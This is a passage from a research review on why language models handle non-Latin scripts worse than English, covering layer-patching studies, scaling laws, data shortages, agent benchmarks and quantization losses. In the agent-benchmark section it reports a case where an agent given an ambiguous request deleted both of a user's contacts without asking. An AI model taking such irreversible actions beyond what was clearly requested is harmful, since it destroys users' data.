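| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

All three models first defaulted towards English, then settled the content one layer later, and settled on a particular target language much later. This agrees with the main point of the translation barrier hypothesis, that models settle the content before the target language. The steps were less distinct in Llama, where the changes built up over several layers.

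Patching switched a model to English much more reliably than to other languages. In Gemma, it changed the output to English in 68% to 94% of cases, but it changed Khmer to Chinese in only 44% and Ukrainian to Russian in 8%. Qian and Scherrer patched only one prompt position at a time, so the model may store its choice of target language partly at other positions.

### Latin letters on the way to other scripts

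Some models also produce romanized fragments of a word before its native script. *RomanLens* (Saji, Husain and colleagues, 2025) calls this latent romanization. When Llama 2 7B translated the French "porte" (door) into the Hindi "darwaza", some layers between 20 and 29 produced Latin fragments such as "aza" before the Devanagari letters appeared.

To measure how common romanized tokens were, researchers examined the last ten layers of Gemma 2 9B as it translated English words into seven languages. They counted a romanized token only if the lens gave it a probability above 10%. Tokens passed this threshold in translations into Hindi, Gujarati, Tamil, Telugu, Malayalam and Georgian, but not Chinese.

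Models probably don't need to go through Latin letters to write other scripts, because romanized tokens appeared at low rates. In most languages, they appeared in no more than about 1% of cases when the model was choosing the first token of a word, which usually does most to determine the word, and in up to 20% when it was choosing the last. The lens may also miss some native-script tokens that the tokenizer has split into bytes, which would make the Latin ones more prominent.

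Two other results suggest that models can produce Latin script more easily from their middle layers. When Gemma answered in romanized Tamil or Malayalam, the target word emerged one or two layers earlier than in native script. When Saji and colleagues patched in the vector for a word, it had nearly the same effect whether the original input was in native or Latin script. The difference between scripts therefore seemed to lie more in producing the word than in representing its meaning.

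*The Latin Substrate*, by Gurgurov, Saji, Trinley and colleagues, found romanized fragments in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. When the model was asked to rewrite Malayalam words in Devanagari, Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek letters, fragments appeared in its upper layers for all five scripts. They were more common than in the translation tests, perhaps because converting a word between scripts depends on its sound, which models often see spelled in Latin letters.

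### A switch for non-Latin scripts

The same team then looked for the parts of the model that control its choice of script. They focused on attention heads, which move information from one position in a text to another. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 in each layer. The team took 50 sentences in both native script and Latin letters, patched one head at a time, and measured how far the model's next-token prediction shifted towards either script.

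Five attention heads between layers 20 and 30 had by far the strongest effect in favour of Devanagari. Latin script had no comparable group and depended on small contributions from many heads.

Patching all five heads at every token changed the model's answers from romanized Hindi to Devanagari on all 70 test prompts. Patching them only at the first token changed the script on 36%, so the model seems to select its script repeatedly during generation. Patching only the three strongest heads had no effect, and neither did patching five random heads. Patching the five heads in the opposite direction at every token changed 77% of answers from Devanagari to Latin letters.

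Switching off the ten strongest heads changed 20% of the Devanagari answers to Latin script, but no Latin answers to Devanagari. Latin script is evidently something of a default, although the model must have more than one way to produce Devanagari, since the other 80% of answers didn't change to Latin. Heads identified using Hindi or Arabic also switched the script in most of the other languages tested, including Russian, Greek and Japanese. The Aya Expanse models had a similar imbalance between Latin and non-Latin scripts, but with different heads.

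Switching the script doesn't correct a misunderstanding. When asked in romanized Marathi for a short story, Llama 3.1 8B began describing a recipe in romanized Hindi, apparently because it treated "gosht", the Marathi word for "story", as the Hindi word for "meat". Patching the heads switched the output to Devanagari, but the model described an imaginary Gujarati speciality instead of telling a story.

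### The same sentence in two alphabets

If a model handles two scripts differently mainly when it writes, the same sentence in both scripts should produce similar internal vectors. Karne tested this with 30 Serbian sentences in Latin and Cyrillic letters, using Gemma 3 models of 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Karne used a second neural network, called a sparse autoencoder, to break each vector into recurring patterns called features, then compared the features active for each version using the Jaccard similarity described earlier.

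| Sentences compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Same sentence, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.58 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, same script | 0.54 |
| Sentence and its paraphrase, different scripts | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences, Latin and Cyrillic | 0.28 |

For two sentences with 100 active features each, a similarity of 0.58 means that they share about 73 features, while 0.28 means about 44. Changing the alphabet altered the features slightly less than rewording the sentence did, even though the two alphabets share no tokens. The similarity between alphabets rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.57 at 4 billion parameters, 0.62 at 12 billion and 0.65 in the largest. None of the models was in the 7B class, but a 7B model would probably fall between the 4B and 12B results.

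This is evidence that models represent much of a sentence's meaning the same way across scripts, at least in a language with plenty of text in both scripts. The study didn't test whether these shared features affect what a model writes. Verma and colleagues, whose contrasting results on romanized text appear above, switched off groups of units and found that writing suffered most without the units that responded the same way despite changes in spelling or word order.

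### How much of the writing gap does this explain?

These results are consistent with cases where a model understands a text but answers in the wrong language, as when Llama 3 8B writes its summaries in English. A failure in the second step would also explain why Llama 3.1 8B reads Kazakh far better than it writes it. But none of these studies traced either problem inside the model.

Choosing the wrong script is only a small part of the problem. *Recognized but Not Produced* (2026) asked several models for words for family relationships in different languages and analysed 2,758 failures. Only 17% of the failed answers contained no characters in the requested script. In 58%, the model gave a different family term in the right language. These errors may come from weak vocabulary, which switching scripts wouldn't fix.

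*Changing the Script Is Not Recovering the Answer* (Nonesung, Siwathammarat and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a change of language would bring out answers that a model already had. The tests used three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that answer questions about text in images. Only 9% to 15% of the failed Thai answers, and under 3% of the Hindi ones, were written mainly in the wrong script. Patching in a vector from the same question in English produced at least a partial match to the English answer in 15% to 43% of the Thai failures. With a vector from a different question, the output still often changed to Latin script, but only about 5% of answers matched even partially, and none matched exactly. Most of the apparent recoveries therefore depended on information from the English run of the same question.

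That result limits what patching can prove, but it is weaker evidence about ordinary writing because most of the models' difficulty was in reading the images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.34 out of 1 in Thai when given only the image and 0.85 when also given the passage as text.

Longer reasoning may fail for a different reason. *Why Do Multilingual Reasoning Gaps Emerge in Reasoning Language Models?* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B, a model smaller than the 7B class, lost accuracy in other languages mainly because it misunderstood the questions. Translating only the roughly 20% of questions it seemed likely to misunderstand worked nearly as well as translating all of them.

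## Why have larger models and more training data not closed the gap?

Larger models and larger training sets have raised scores in almost every language, but they have raised English scores too. If a language keeps the same small share of a growing training set, models make fewer errors in it but still perform worse than in English. Developers can raise its share, but for many languages they soon run out of new text, and adding languages leaves less of a small model's limited capacity for each one. The remaining gap can be only a few points on an easy test but wide on a harder one.

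### A fixed share of a larger total

Meta reported that 89.7% of Llama 2's training tokens were English. *ATLAS* (Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2025) puts the non-English share for Llama 3 at 8%. The share of other languages didn't necessarily fall, because the remaining 10.3% of Llama 2's data included computer code. Developers rarely publish such figures for newer models.

An invented example shows what happens when the total grows and the shares stay the same:

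| | Smaller training set | Larger training set |
|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 2 trillion | 16 trillion |
| English (90%) | 1.8 trillion | 14.4 trillion |
| Hindi (0.1%) | 2 billion | 16 billion |
| English tokens per Hindi token | 900 | 900 |

The model reads eight times as much Hindi, which should help it considerably. It also reads eight times as much English.

Scaling laws, formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, can be used to estimate the effect of more training data. They usually make the part of a model's prediction error that comes from limited data proportional to 1/*D*^β, where *D* is the number of training tokens. When Longpre and colleagues trained models on one language at a time, the best-fitting β was 0.41 for English and 0.39 for Hindi. With a β of 0.4 for both, eight times as much text cuts this part of the error by 56% in each language, and the difference between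 the languages shrinks by the same percentage. But if the languages differ only in their amount of training text, Hindi's data-related error remains about 15 times that of English.

This calculation ignores anything the model learns about Hindi from English. The team's fits for multilingual models also have smaller exponents, so errors would fall more slowly in those models, though at similar rates in Hindi and English.

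### How much text is left to add

A developer could break this pattern by giving Hindi a larger share, as long as there is enough Hindi to use. Longpre and colleagues counted the unique tokens for several languages in MADLAD-400, a large collection of web text in more than 400 languages:

| Language | Script | Unique tokens | Compared with English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 2.8 trillion | 100% |
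| Russian | Cyrillic | 705 billion | 25% |
| French | Latin | 363 billion | 13% |
| Chinese | Chinese | 125 billion | 4.5% |
| Hindi | Devanagari | 7.9 billion | 0.28% |
| Swahili | Latin | 0.77 billion | 0.03% |

Other collections may contain more Hindi, but English would still be far ahead.

Once a model has read all the available text, it can only read it again. *ATLAS* includes a formula for how much repeated text is worth. If a language has *U* unique tokens and the model reads *D* tokens of it, the effective amount is

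*S*(*D*) = *D*, if *D* ≤ *U*;

*S*(*D*) = *U* × [1 + (1 − *e*^(−λ(*D*/*U* − 1))) / λ], if *D* > *U*.

The parameter λ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. With λ = 1, chosen only as an illustration, reading all the text twice is worth 1.63 times as much as reading it once, and reading it four times is worth 1.95 times as much. At this λ, no amount of repetition would be worth more than twice as much as a single reading.

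In models trained by Longpre and colleagues, the error curves for six languages ran nearly parallel as model size and data grew, which suggests that Hindi and Swahili benefit from additional text about as much as English does. But the Hindi and Swahili curves flattened after many repetitions of the training text.

Even a mixture that gives non-English languages a large share soon reaches this limit. The team trained some models on 1 trillion tokens, with only 5% for English and 1.42% for each of several dozen other languages, including Hindi. Hindi's share is enough to go through all the Hindi text in MADLAD-400 almost twice. With the same shares, training on 16 trillion tokens would go through that text about 29 times.

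The shortage also affects how developers can build a model for a single language. In the team's tests of models with 2 billion parameters, continuing to train a multilingual model worked better at first than training from scratch. Training from scratch overtook it only after 144 to 283 billion tokens, depending on the language. A developer would have to repeat the Hindi text at least 18 times to train on that many tokens.

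### More languages in one model

Languages also share a model's parameters, which reduces performance in each language. Researchers call this loss the curse of multilinguality. To measure it, Longpre and colleagues trained models on between 1 and 50 languages, with the same number of tokens for every language in a mixture. The models ranged from 10 million to 8 billion parameters, so the largest falls within the 7B class.

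They fitted the prediction error for each language, *L*, with

*L* = *L*∞ + *A* × *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* × *K*^ψ / *D*^β.

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens per language. *L*∞ is the error that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The middle term is the error from limited capacity, and the last is the error from limited data. The two exponents on *K* show what additional languages do:

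- φ is 0.11, so additional languages increase the error from limited capacity.
- ψ is −0.04, so additional languages slightly reduce the error from limited data, because the languages help one another.

If a model is trained on 50 languages instead of one, with the same amount of text in each, the capacity error rises by 54% (50^0.11 ≈ 1.54) and the data error falls by 14%. If the total amount of text stays the same instead, each language gets a fiftieth of it and the data error rises too.

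The formula also gives the least computation needed to add languages without making the model worse at any existing one. To cover four times as many languages, a developer needs 1.4 times the parameters and 2.74 times the total tokens, so training takes 3.8 times the computation. Each language gets 32% less text, but what the model learns from the other languages makes up the difference.

Giving a 7-billion-parameter model 1.4 times as many parameters brings it to nearly 10 billion, which takes it out of its size class. A developer who has to keep the model small can compensate with more text, but only up to a point. Quadrupling the number of languages raises the error caused by limited model size by 16%. If that error already makes up more than about 86% of the model's reducible error, the increase alone will push it above the previous total, and no amount of data can restore the model's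 earlier performance.

Longpre and colleagues describe the curse of multilinguality as mild, and it doesn't explain why languages with non-Latin scripts in particular do worse. The exponents were similar for all eight languages that the team fitted separately, and English lost the most from multilingual training because it gains the least from other languages. A developer judged mainly on English scores therefore has a reason to keep other languages' shares of the training data small.

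The formula assumes equal amounts of text in every language and does not account for repeated text. No developer could meet those conditions for Khmer or Amharic, so adding such languages probably takes more resources than the formula predicts.

### What a shared script contributes

The benefit of adding a language depends on which languages are already there. For a target language, *ATLAS* therefore counts text in other languages at a discount:

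effective data = *S*(target) + Σ τᵢ × *S*(language *i*) + τₒ × *S*(all other languages).

Each τ is the value of a token in another language relative to a token in the target language. If τ were 0.1 for Spanish text in a Portuguese model, ten Spanish tokens would be worth one Portuguese token. The formula gives a separate weight to each of the three languages that most often appear alongside the target in training.

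These weights make the formula better at predicting results for new mixtures of languages. On mixtures not used to fit it, the formula explained 82% of the variation in error with individual weights and 66% without them. An earlier formula that groups languages by family explained 70%.

To find out which languages help each other, the team also measured transfer directly. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on 42 billion tokens of a target language, then trained a second model on equal parts of that language and another one. If the other language makes no difference, the bilingual model should need 84 billion tokens to reach the same error, half of them in the target language. The transfer score is

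score = −(tokens the bilingual model needs − 2 × 42 billion) / 42 billion.

A score of 0 means the other language neither helps nor hurts. Language pairs with the same script averaged −0.23, equivalent to about 94 billion tokens on this scale, and pairs with different scripts averaged −0.39, or about 100 billion. The typical second language therefore slowed learning at this size, and a language in another script slowed it more. Sharing a language family also helped, but less than sharing a script.

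Longpre and colleagues attribute the effect of script mainly to shared pieces of vocabulary, which fits the finding that facts don't cross between separate sets of tokens. Von Rad and colleagues imitated Longpre's tokenizer. Fairer tokenizers hardly changed transfer, so the tokenizer is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

There are exceptions in both directions. Hebrew, which has its own script, was among the five most helpful partners for 11 of 30 target languages, compared with 19 for English, 16 for French and 13 for Spanish. Urdu and Pashto, both written in Arabic script, had strongly negative scores with every other language. The team measured only 80 or 90 of the scores directly and estimated the rest from how a multilingual model changed when they trained it further on one language. The estimates matched the measured scores well, but they are less reliable for languages unlike those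 measured.

Incompatible language pairs, such as English and Chinese, did less harm in larger models, where their scores moved towards zero. Longer training did not reduce the harm. The difference between compatible and incompatible pairs appeared early in training and stayed about the same, so adding more of the same data is unlikely to remove it.

### Small and large models on the same questions

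The most direct way to test the effect of size is to give the same questions to a small and a large model from one family. Hossen, Rahman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?*, did this in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu, which use four different scripts. They tested Qwen3 with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion, and Llama 3.2 with 1 and 3 billion, all smaller than the 7B class.

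The table gives accuracy for the small model and then the large one. "Others" is the average of Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. (The gaps come from unrounded scores.)

| Test | Family | English | Others | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading (Belebele) | Qwen3 | 72.2 → 88.3 | 40.8 → 69.9 | 31.4 → 18.5 |
| Reading (Belebele) | Gemma 3 | 50.2 → 87.0 | 35.3 → 66.5 | 15.0 → 20.5 |
| Reading (Belebele) | Llama 3.2 | 48.7 → 84.6 | 33.0 → 56.4 | 15.7 → 28.1 |
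| Knowledge (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | Qwen3 | 29.9 → 38.0 | 17.7 → 26.4 | 12.2 → 11.6 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | Gemma 3 | 17.6 → 31.0 | 15.1 → 24.3 | 2.5 → 6.7 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-ProX-Lite) | Llama 3.2 | 14.0 → 32.8 | 15.0 → 20.5 | −1.1 → 12.3 |
| Topics (SIB-200) | Qwen3 | 78.4 → 86.8 | 74.2 → 83.5 | 4.2 → 3.3 |
| Topics (SIB-200) | Gemma 3 | 59.3 → 88.2 | 51.6 → 85.5 | 7.7 → 2.8 |
| Topics (SIB-200) | Llama 3.2 | 70.6 → 88.7 | 52.9 → 81.4 | 17.7 → 7.4 |

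The larger model was more accurate in every language on every test, but the gap still widened in four of the nine comparisons. On Belebele, the larger Gemma 3 model scored 37 points higher than the smaller one in English and 31 points higher in the other languages, so the gap grew by nearly 6 points even though the larger model is far more useful in Hindi.

Correcting for guessing changes the result, as it did for successive generations of 7B-class models. On Belebele, the share of English ability that the models kept in the other three languages rose with model size, from 33% to 71% in Qwen3, from 41% to 67% in Gemma 3 and from 34% to 53% in Llama 3.2. By this measure, size helped the weaker languages more than English in all three families. The small Gemma and Llama models had narrow gaps mainly because their English scores were low too.

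The study has no second Latin-script language, so these are gaps from English, not script gaps.

Hossen and colleagues focused mainly on a cheaper system, in which a small model answers most questions and passes those where its confidence is lowest to a large model. When the small Qwen3 model passed on half of all the Belebele questions, these included 28% of the English questions and 55% to 59% of those in each of the other languages. Most of the questions the large model received were therefore in non-Latin scripts, but the combined system still scored 81.6% in English and averaged 61.2% in the other languages.

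This arrangement works only if the small model's confidence predicts which of its answers the large model could correct. On the knowledge test, confidence predicted this barely better than chance. Of the fifth of answers that the small models were most confident in, 63% to 86% were wrong.

### When a better average hides a wider spread

*Quantifying Language Disparities in Multilingual Large Language Models* (Hu, Vulić and Korhonen, 2025) examines the same question by reanalysing 1,364 published scores from 13 models and model variants on 11 datasets. Simple averages of these scores can mislead because each dataset covers different languages. Haitian Creole, for example, appeared in only one test, which was fairly easy. Its average score placed it among the ten best-served languages, but adjusting for the test's difficulty lowered it to 34th.

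To make that allowance, they broke each score down into

score = overall average + language effect + task effect + model effect + noise.

The performance potential for a given language and task is the score of a typical model, calculated by leaving out the model effect and the noise. A model's realisation ratio is its actual score divided by this potential. Disparity is the standard deviation of a model's ratios divided by their mean, so a lower value means that the model performs more evenly relative to what is typical.

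An invented case shows how a better model can be more uneven. Suppose that typical models score 80 in English and 50 in Hindi:

| Model | English | Hindi | Ratios | Mean ratio | Disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 96 | 45 | 1.2 and 0.9 | 1.05 | 14% |
| B | 72 | 45 | 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.90 | 0% |

Model A has the higher average and the larger disparity. Both models score 45 in Hindi, so Hindi speakers are no worse off using Model A, but its entire advantage is in English.

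Hu and colleagues found that a higher average doesn't guarantee a smaller disparity between languages. GPT-4 had a higher mean ratio than mBERT and mT5-Base, two much smaller and older multilingual models trained for the individual tasks, but it was less even across languages. In OpenAI's own series, however, each newer model was both better and more even, so it would be wrong to conclude that progress usually makes disparities worse. The scores come from a 2023 collection, so they are out of date as a guide to particular models.

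The measure also sets a low standard for languages that most models handle badly, because it bases each language's potential on existing models. Model B has no disparity by this measure, yet it scores 27 points lower in Hindi than in English. The measure can therefore show that one model treats languages more evenly than its peers, but it can't show that the script gap has closed.

### Frontier models as agents

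If size alone could close the gap, models many times larger than the 7B class should no longer show it. *OmnilingualGAIA2* tests seven such models as agents on a simulated phone, where they must use apps such as email and a calendar to complete tasks. The paper uses machine translations of the tasks and the phone's contents in ten languages.

A task counts as solved if an agent succeeds in at least one of three attempts. By that standard, the agents did 8.8 to 18.4 points worse in the average translated language than in English. The published results for individual languages also allow a comparison by script. The table covers six of the seven agents, and each language counts equally. (The last two columns come from unrounded scores.)

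| Agent | English | Seven other Latin-script languages | Chinese, Japanese and Hindi | Drop from English to other Latin | Further drop to non-Latin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 82.7 | 74.7 | 71.2 | 8.0 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.4 | 60.5 | 53.8 | 7.9 | 6.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.2 | 54.3 | 50.9 | 7.9 | 3.4 |
| Kimi 2.6 | 66.5 | 55.1 | 52.1 | 11.4 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 62.2 | 52.6 | 44.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 |
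| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 56.6 | 40.4 | 32.9 | 16.2 | 7.6 |

For all six agents, performance drops more between English and other Latin-script languages than between those languages and non-Latin-script ones. There is still a script gap, and it is about twice as large in the two Qwen models as in Claude, Gemini or Kimi. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have released newer models than those in the table.

To see how the gap changes with size, the same study ran four Qwen3.5 models, scoring them on the average single attempt. Three of them are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. In order of overall score, the results were:

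| Qwen3.5 model | Parameters used per token | English | Other Latin-script languages | Chinese, Japanese and Hindi | Script gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35B | 3 billion | 17.8 | 11.7 | 5.1 | 6.6 |
| 122B | 10 billion | 19.7 | 13.8 | 8.5 | 5.3 |
| 27B | 27 billion | 27.5 | 19.3 | 11.9 | 7.4 |
| 397B | 17 billion | 31.6 | 21.8 | 11.8 | 10.0 |

Between the last two models, scores rose by 4 points in English and 2.5 in the other Latin-script languages, but not at all in the non-Latin ones. The paper concludes that a larger model from the same family doesn't close the gap. The study left out the smallest Qwen3.5 models because they couldn't use the tools reliably, so the evidence is weaker for the 7B class.

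Raising Claude's reasoning effort from high to very high didn't solve the problem either. Its average shortfall in Italian, Japanese and Turkish fell only from 9.2 points to 7.8.

### How much of that gap is script?

To explain the weak results in Chinese, Japanese and Hindi, the researchers had another model sort Claude's failures in those languages. They attributed the failures in 88 of 939 scenarios (9%) to script. Claude typically searched for a name in Chinese characters when the app had stored it in Latin letters, or the reverse. In many of these cases, Claude mentioned both forms in its written reasoning but still searched for only one. Large reasoning models have similar trouble with names when they answer factual questions across scripts.

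The paper estimates that these mistakes lower Claude's scores by about 2 points, which it describes as roughly half of the gap to Latin-script languages such as Spanish and Indonesian. That proportion depends on the baseline. In the published scores, the non-Latin languages are 3.5 points behind the average of all seven Latin-script languages, so 2 points would be a little over half of the gap. They are 6.5 points behind Spanish and Indonesian alone, so 2 points would be less than a third. They are 11.5 points behind English, and script handling explains about a sixth of that gap.

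Translation errors also complicate the comparison. Across all ten languages, the researchers attributed 55% of Claude's shortfall from English to the model, 35% to faulty translation and 10% to the software that judged the answers. Faulty translation accounted for 48% of the shortfall in Hindi and 45% in Chinese, but only 24% in Spanish. Some of the apparent script gap may therefore come from the test rather than the model, though the estimates for single languages are rough because each rests on about 15 scenarios.

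Some failures had nothing to do with script. One task asked the agent to "delete my contact from the US" when the phone had two American contacts. In English, the singular "contact" conflicts with there being two, and Claude asked which one the user meant. The Chinese, Japanese and Indonesian versions don't mark the singular, and Claude deleted both. Indonesian uses the Latin alphabet, so better handling of scripts wouldn't have helped.

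### Fewer points behind, but still behind

A gap can shrink in points while the order of the languages stays the same. Gemma 3's gap in topic classification fell from 7.7 points to 2.8 as the model grew, but English still ranked first. Across Hossen and colleagues' three tests, English ranked first in all nine combinations of test and large model, and in eight of nine for the small models. Among the Qwen3.5 agents, Hindi came last and Japanese second to last at every size.

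The invented training sets at the start of this section would produce this result. If every language gets eight times as much text, all of them improve and none overtakes another. Scores get closer once English has little room left to improve. Qwen3-4B gets most answers right in every language when sorting topics, and it scores 3 points lower in the South Asian languages than in English. On reading comprehension, it scores 18 points lower. A developer who reported only the topic result could say that the gap had almost gone. The topic test has 204 questions per language, so a 3-point lead is about seven questions, and the order on that test may partly be due to chance.

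The ranking of languages sometimes changes between models. Tamil scored below Ilocano in the comprehension estimates for Llama 3.1 8B but above it for Gemma 2 9B, a model of almost the same size. More training text overall would not explain this if both languages kept the same share of it, so the two developers must have differed in something else, such as how much Tamil text they included or how their tokenizers split it. Claude 4.7 Opus also did slightly better in Hindi than in German or Italian on the agent tasks, even though German and Italian use the Latin script and have far more text online.

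## What does the gap cost users once a model is compressed and deployed?

People who run a 7B-class model on a laptop or phone usually run a compressed copy. Compressing models of this size to 8 bits per parameter does little measurable harm in the languages researchers have tested. At 4 bits the losses are larger and often, though not always, worse in non-Latin scripts. At 3 bits they can be severe. Many languages also need more tokens than English for the same text, whether or not the model is compressed. With Qwen2.5-7B's tokenizer, Hindi takes more than four times as many tokens as English, and Odia nearly ten times as many.

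### How quantization works

Quantizing Qwen2.5-7B from 16 bits per parameter to 4 shrinks it from 15.2 gigabytes to about 4. The compressed model can also generate text faster, because the hardware reads fewer bytes from memory for each token. *Estimating Silenced Tokens in Quantized LLMs* (Pappalardo, 2026) counted 56.1 million downloads of quantized copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a fifth of the model's total on the sharing site Hugging Face. The true share is probably higher, because the count omits copies that don't name their original model and users who download the original and compress it themselves.

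The simplest method rounds every parameter to the nearest multiple of a fixed step. With *N* bits,

step = largest absolute value / (2^(*N* − 1) − 1).

If the largest of four parameters is 0.70, the step at 4 bits is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1. The computer stores the parameters as the whole numbers 7, −3, 1 and 0, and multiplies them by 0.1 when it runs the model.

| Original | 8 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
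| 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| −0.31 | −0.309 | −0.30 | −0.23 |
| 0.12 | 0.121 | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| 0.04 | 0.039 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

One unusually large parameter makes the step coarser for all the others, so most software calculates a separate step for each small group, often of 128 parameters. Two popular methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text through the model and adjust the rounding to protect the parameters that matter most for that text. This is called calibration. The sample is usually in English, which is one reason to expect larger losses in other languages.

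### Automatic tests and human judges

*How Does Quantization Affect Multilingual LLMs?* (Marchisio, Dash and colleagues, 2024) tested four Cohere models with 8 to 103 billion parameters. In the smallest, Aya 23 8B, 8-bit compression made almost no difference. At 4 bits, its average score in languages other than English fell from 64.8% to 59.3% on the Belebele reading test and from 34.7% to 32.1% in school mathematics, while translation scores fell by less than 2%. After correction for guessing, the Belebele score fell by 14% of its original value.

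Across all the automatic tests, the 4-bit version of Aya 23 8B scored 3.0% lower than the original in Latin-script languages and 3.7% lower in the others. The contrast was sharper in the 103B model, at 0.7% and 1.9%, but those figures come from a crude form of 4-bit rounding that uses one step size for each column of parameters. Using a separate step size for each small group of parameters cut the losses to 0.4% and 0.7%, removing most of the difference between scripts. Script was also not the only difference between the two groups in the 103B comparison, because the Latin-script languages were all European and related to one another, while the others were Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean.

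Compressing a 103B model to 4 bits caused a loss of 0.3% in French and 1.7% in Japanese on automatic tests, but 16.6% and 16.0% in human evaluations. For the human evaluations, native-level speakers compared the original and compressed models' answers to 150 difficult prompts without knowing which was which.

The two kinds of percentage measure different things, however. The paper expresses a win rate relative to the 50% expected from two equal models, so a loss of 16% means the judges preferred the compressed model in 42% of comparisons. With 150 prompts, chance alone typically moves a win rate by about 4 points. The Spanish and Korean results, both win rates of about 48%, could easily be noise.

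The judges' verdicts also showed no script gap, with an average loss of 10.6% in French and Spanish and 10.3% in Japanese and Korean. On a set of easier prompts, the judges slightly preferred the compressed model's Japanese.

### Calibrating on more than English

If English calibration causes the uneven losses, a multilingual calibration sample should reduce them. *Calibrating Beyond English* (Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B at 4 bits. The study measured perplexity, which reflects how uncertain a model is about the next token. Lower is better, and a perplexity of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens.

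With AWQ, Llama's average perplexity over ten languages was 14.88 after calibration on English and 14.64 after calibration on a multilingual sample. GPTQ was more sensitive to the choice of sample, and the best multilingual one lowered Llama's perplexity by 3.52 points. Lower perplexity mostly did not improve task performance. With GPTQ, accuracy on Global MMLU rose from 48.9% to 50.5%, which could be chance, and calibration on Swahili alone lowered it to 44.3%. Chinese was the only one of the ten languages with a non-Latin script, so the results are better evidence about African languages in Latin script than about the script gap.

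### Different losses in different model families

Two studies from August 2026 show how much the damage depends on the model. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, avoided the calibration problem by using a 4-bit method that needs no sample text. The models had 2 and 4 billion parameters, which makes them smaller than the 7B class. The table gives the 4B versions' accuracy on a hard ten-option exam before and after compression.

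| Language | Script | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | Latin | 65.5 → 61.2 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Swahili | Latin | 49.2 → 42.0 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
| Yoruba | Latin | 23.0 → 18.2 | 3.6 → 2.4 |
| Russian | Cyrillic | 58.5 → 52.9 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 54.4 → 50.3 | 61.9 → 58.3 |
| Japanese | Mixed | 59.0 → 53.2 | 59.0 → 55.1 |
| Arabic | Arabic | 48.6 → 37.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
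| Hindi | Devanagari | 56.8 → 52.9 | 3.6 → 1.5 |

Gemma lost 11 points in Arabic, while Qwen lost fewer than 3. The 2B version of Gemma lost less than 1, so even a model's family doesn't reliably predict which language will lose points. In Hindi, Qwen scored 3.6% before compression, below the 10% that guessing would give, so it was already failing to produce valid answers before what Soualhi describes as a collapse.

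These results don't show a general penalty for non-Latin scripts. Gemma 4 E4B lost an average of 6.2 points in the five non-Latin languages and 6.0 in Swahili and Yoruba, which use Latin script. How much text a language has online may matter more than its script. In a 3.35B model, Salamanca and colleagues found that 4-bit compression did more harm in languages with less text online, although the losses levelled off among those with the least.

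The other August study is more reassuring about the 7B class. In *Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models*, Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin (2026) compressed Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to 8 bits and gave them five tests in Bangla. Nine of the ten scores changed by less than 1 point. The exception was Llama's accuracy on a translated version of MMLU, which fell from 35.8% to 33.3%. A 20-billion-parameter model lost more than half its accuracy on two of the tests, but it was compressed with a different method, so the cause is unclear. The study had no English comparison and no 4-bit models.

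### Three bits, and a correction for each language

Scripts differ most clearly under harsher compression. *Language-Conditional Dequantization* (Thomas, 2026) used GPTQ with English calibration to quantize Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B to 3 bits. The table shows the factor by which perplexity rose and how much of the increase a later correction removed.

| Language | Qwen2.5-3B: increase | Removed | Llama-3.2-3B: increase | Removed |
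|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35× | – | 1.39× | – |
| Spanish | 1.60× | 36% | 1.66× | 52% |
| French | 1.64× | 38% | 1.71× | 54% |
| Russian | 2.12× | 57% | 2.39× | 72% |
| Hindi | 2.73× | 83% | 2.14× | 69% |
| Chinese | 2.39× | 71% | 2.89× | 76% |
| Japanese | 3.04× | 70% | 2.79× | 73% |
| Korean | 3.49× | 75% | 3.00× | 77% |
| Arabic | 4.37× | 79% | 3.65× | 80% |

After compression, perplexity rose more in every language with a non-Latin script than in any Latin-script one. The study didn't test Turkish or Swahili, which use Latin script but are unrelated to English. A language like these would have shown whether script or distance from English matters more.

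The correction leaves the compressed parameters alone and adds a small adjustment to each layer's output:

output = *W*x + *AB*x / 2.

Here *W* holds the compressed parameters, and *A* and *B* are two thin matrices trained on 256 samples of text in one language. Each language adds 0.12% to the number of parameters and takes less than 20 minutes to train. To load the right pair, the software has to identify the language the user is writing in.

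For Arabic in the Qwen model, compression raised perplexity from 8.0 to 34.9, and the correction brought it back down to 13.7, removing 79% of the increase. Thomas reports reductions of 70% to 83% for non-Latin scripts. The figures for Arabic, Chinese, Japanese and Korean run from 70% to 80%, and the 83% is for Hindi in Qwen. A single correction shared by several languages did about as well on average, though it was better for French and worse for Arabic, Japanese and Korean.

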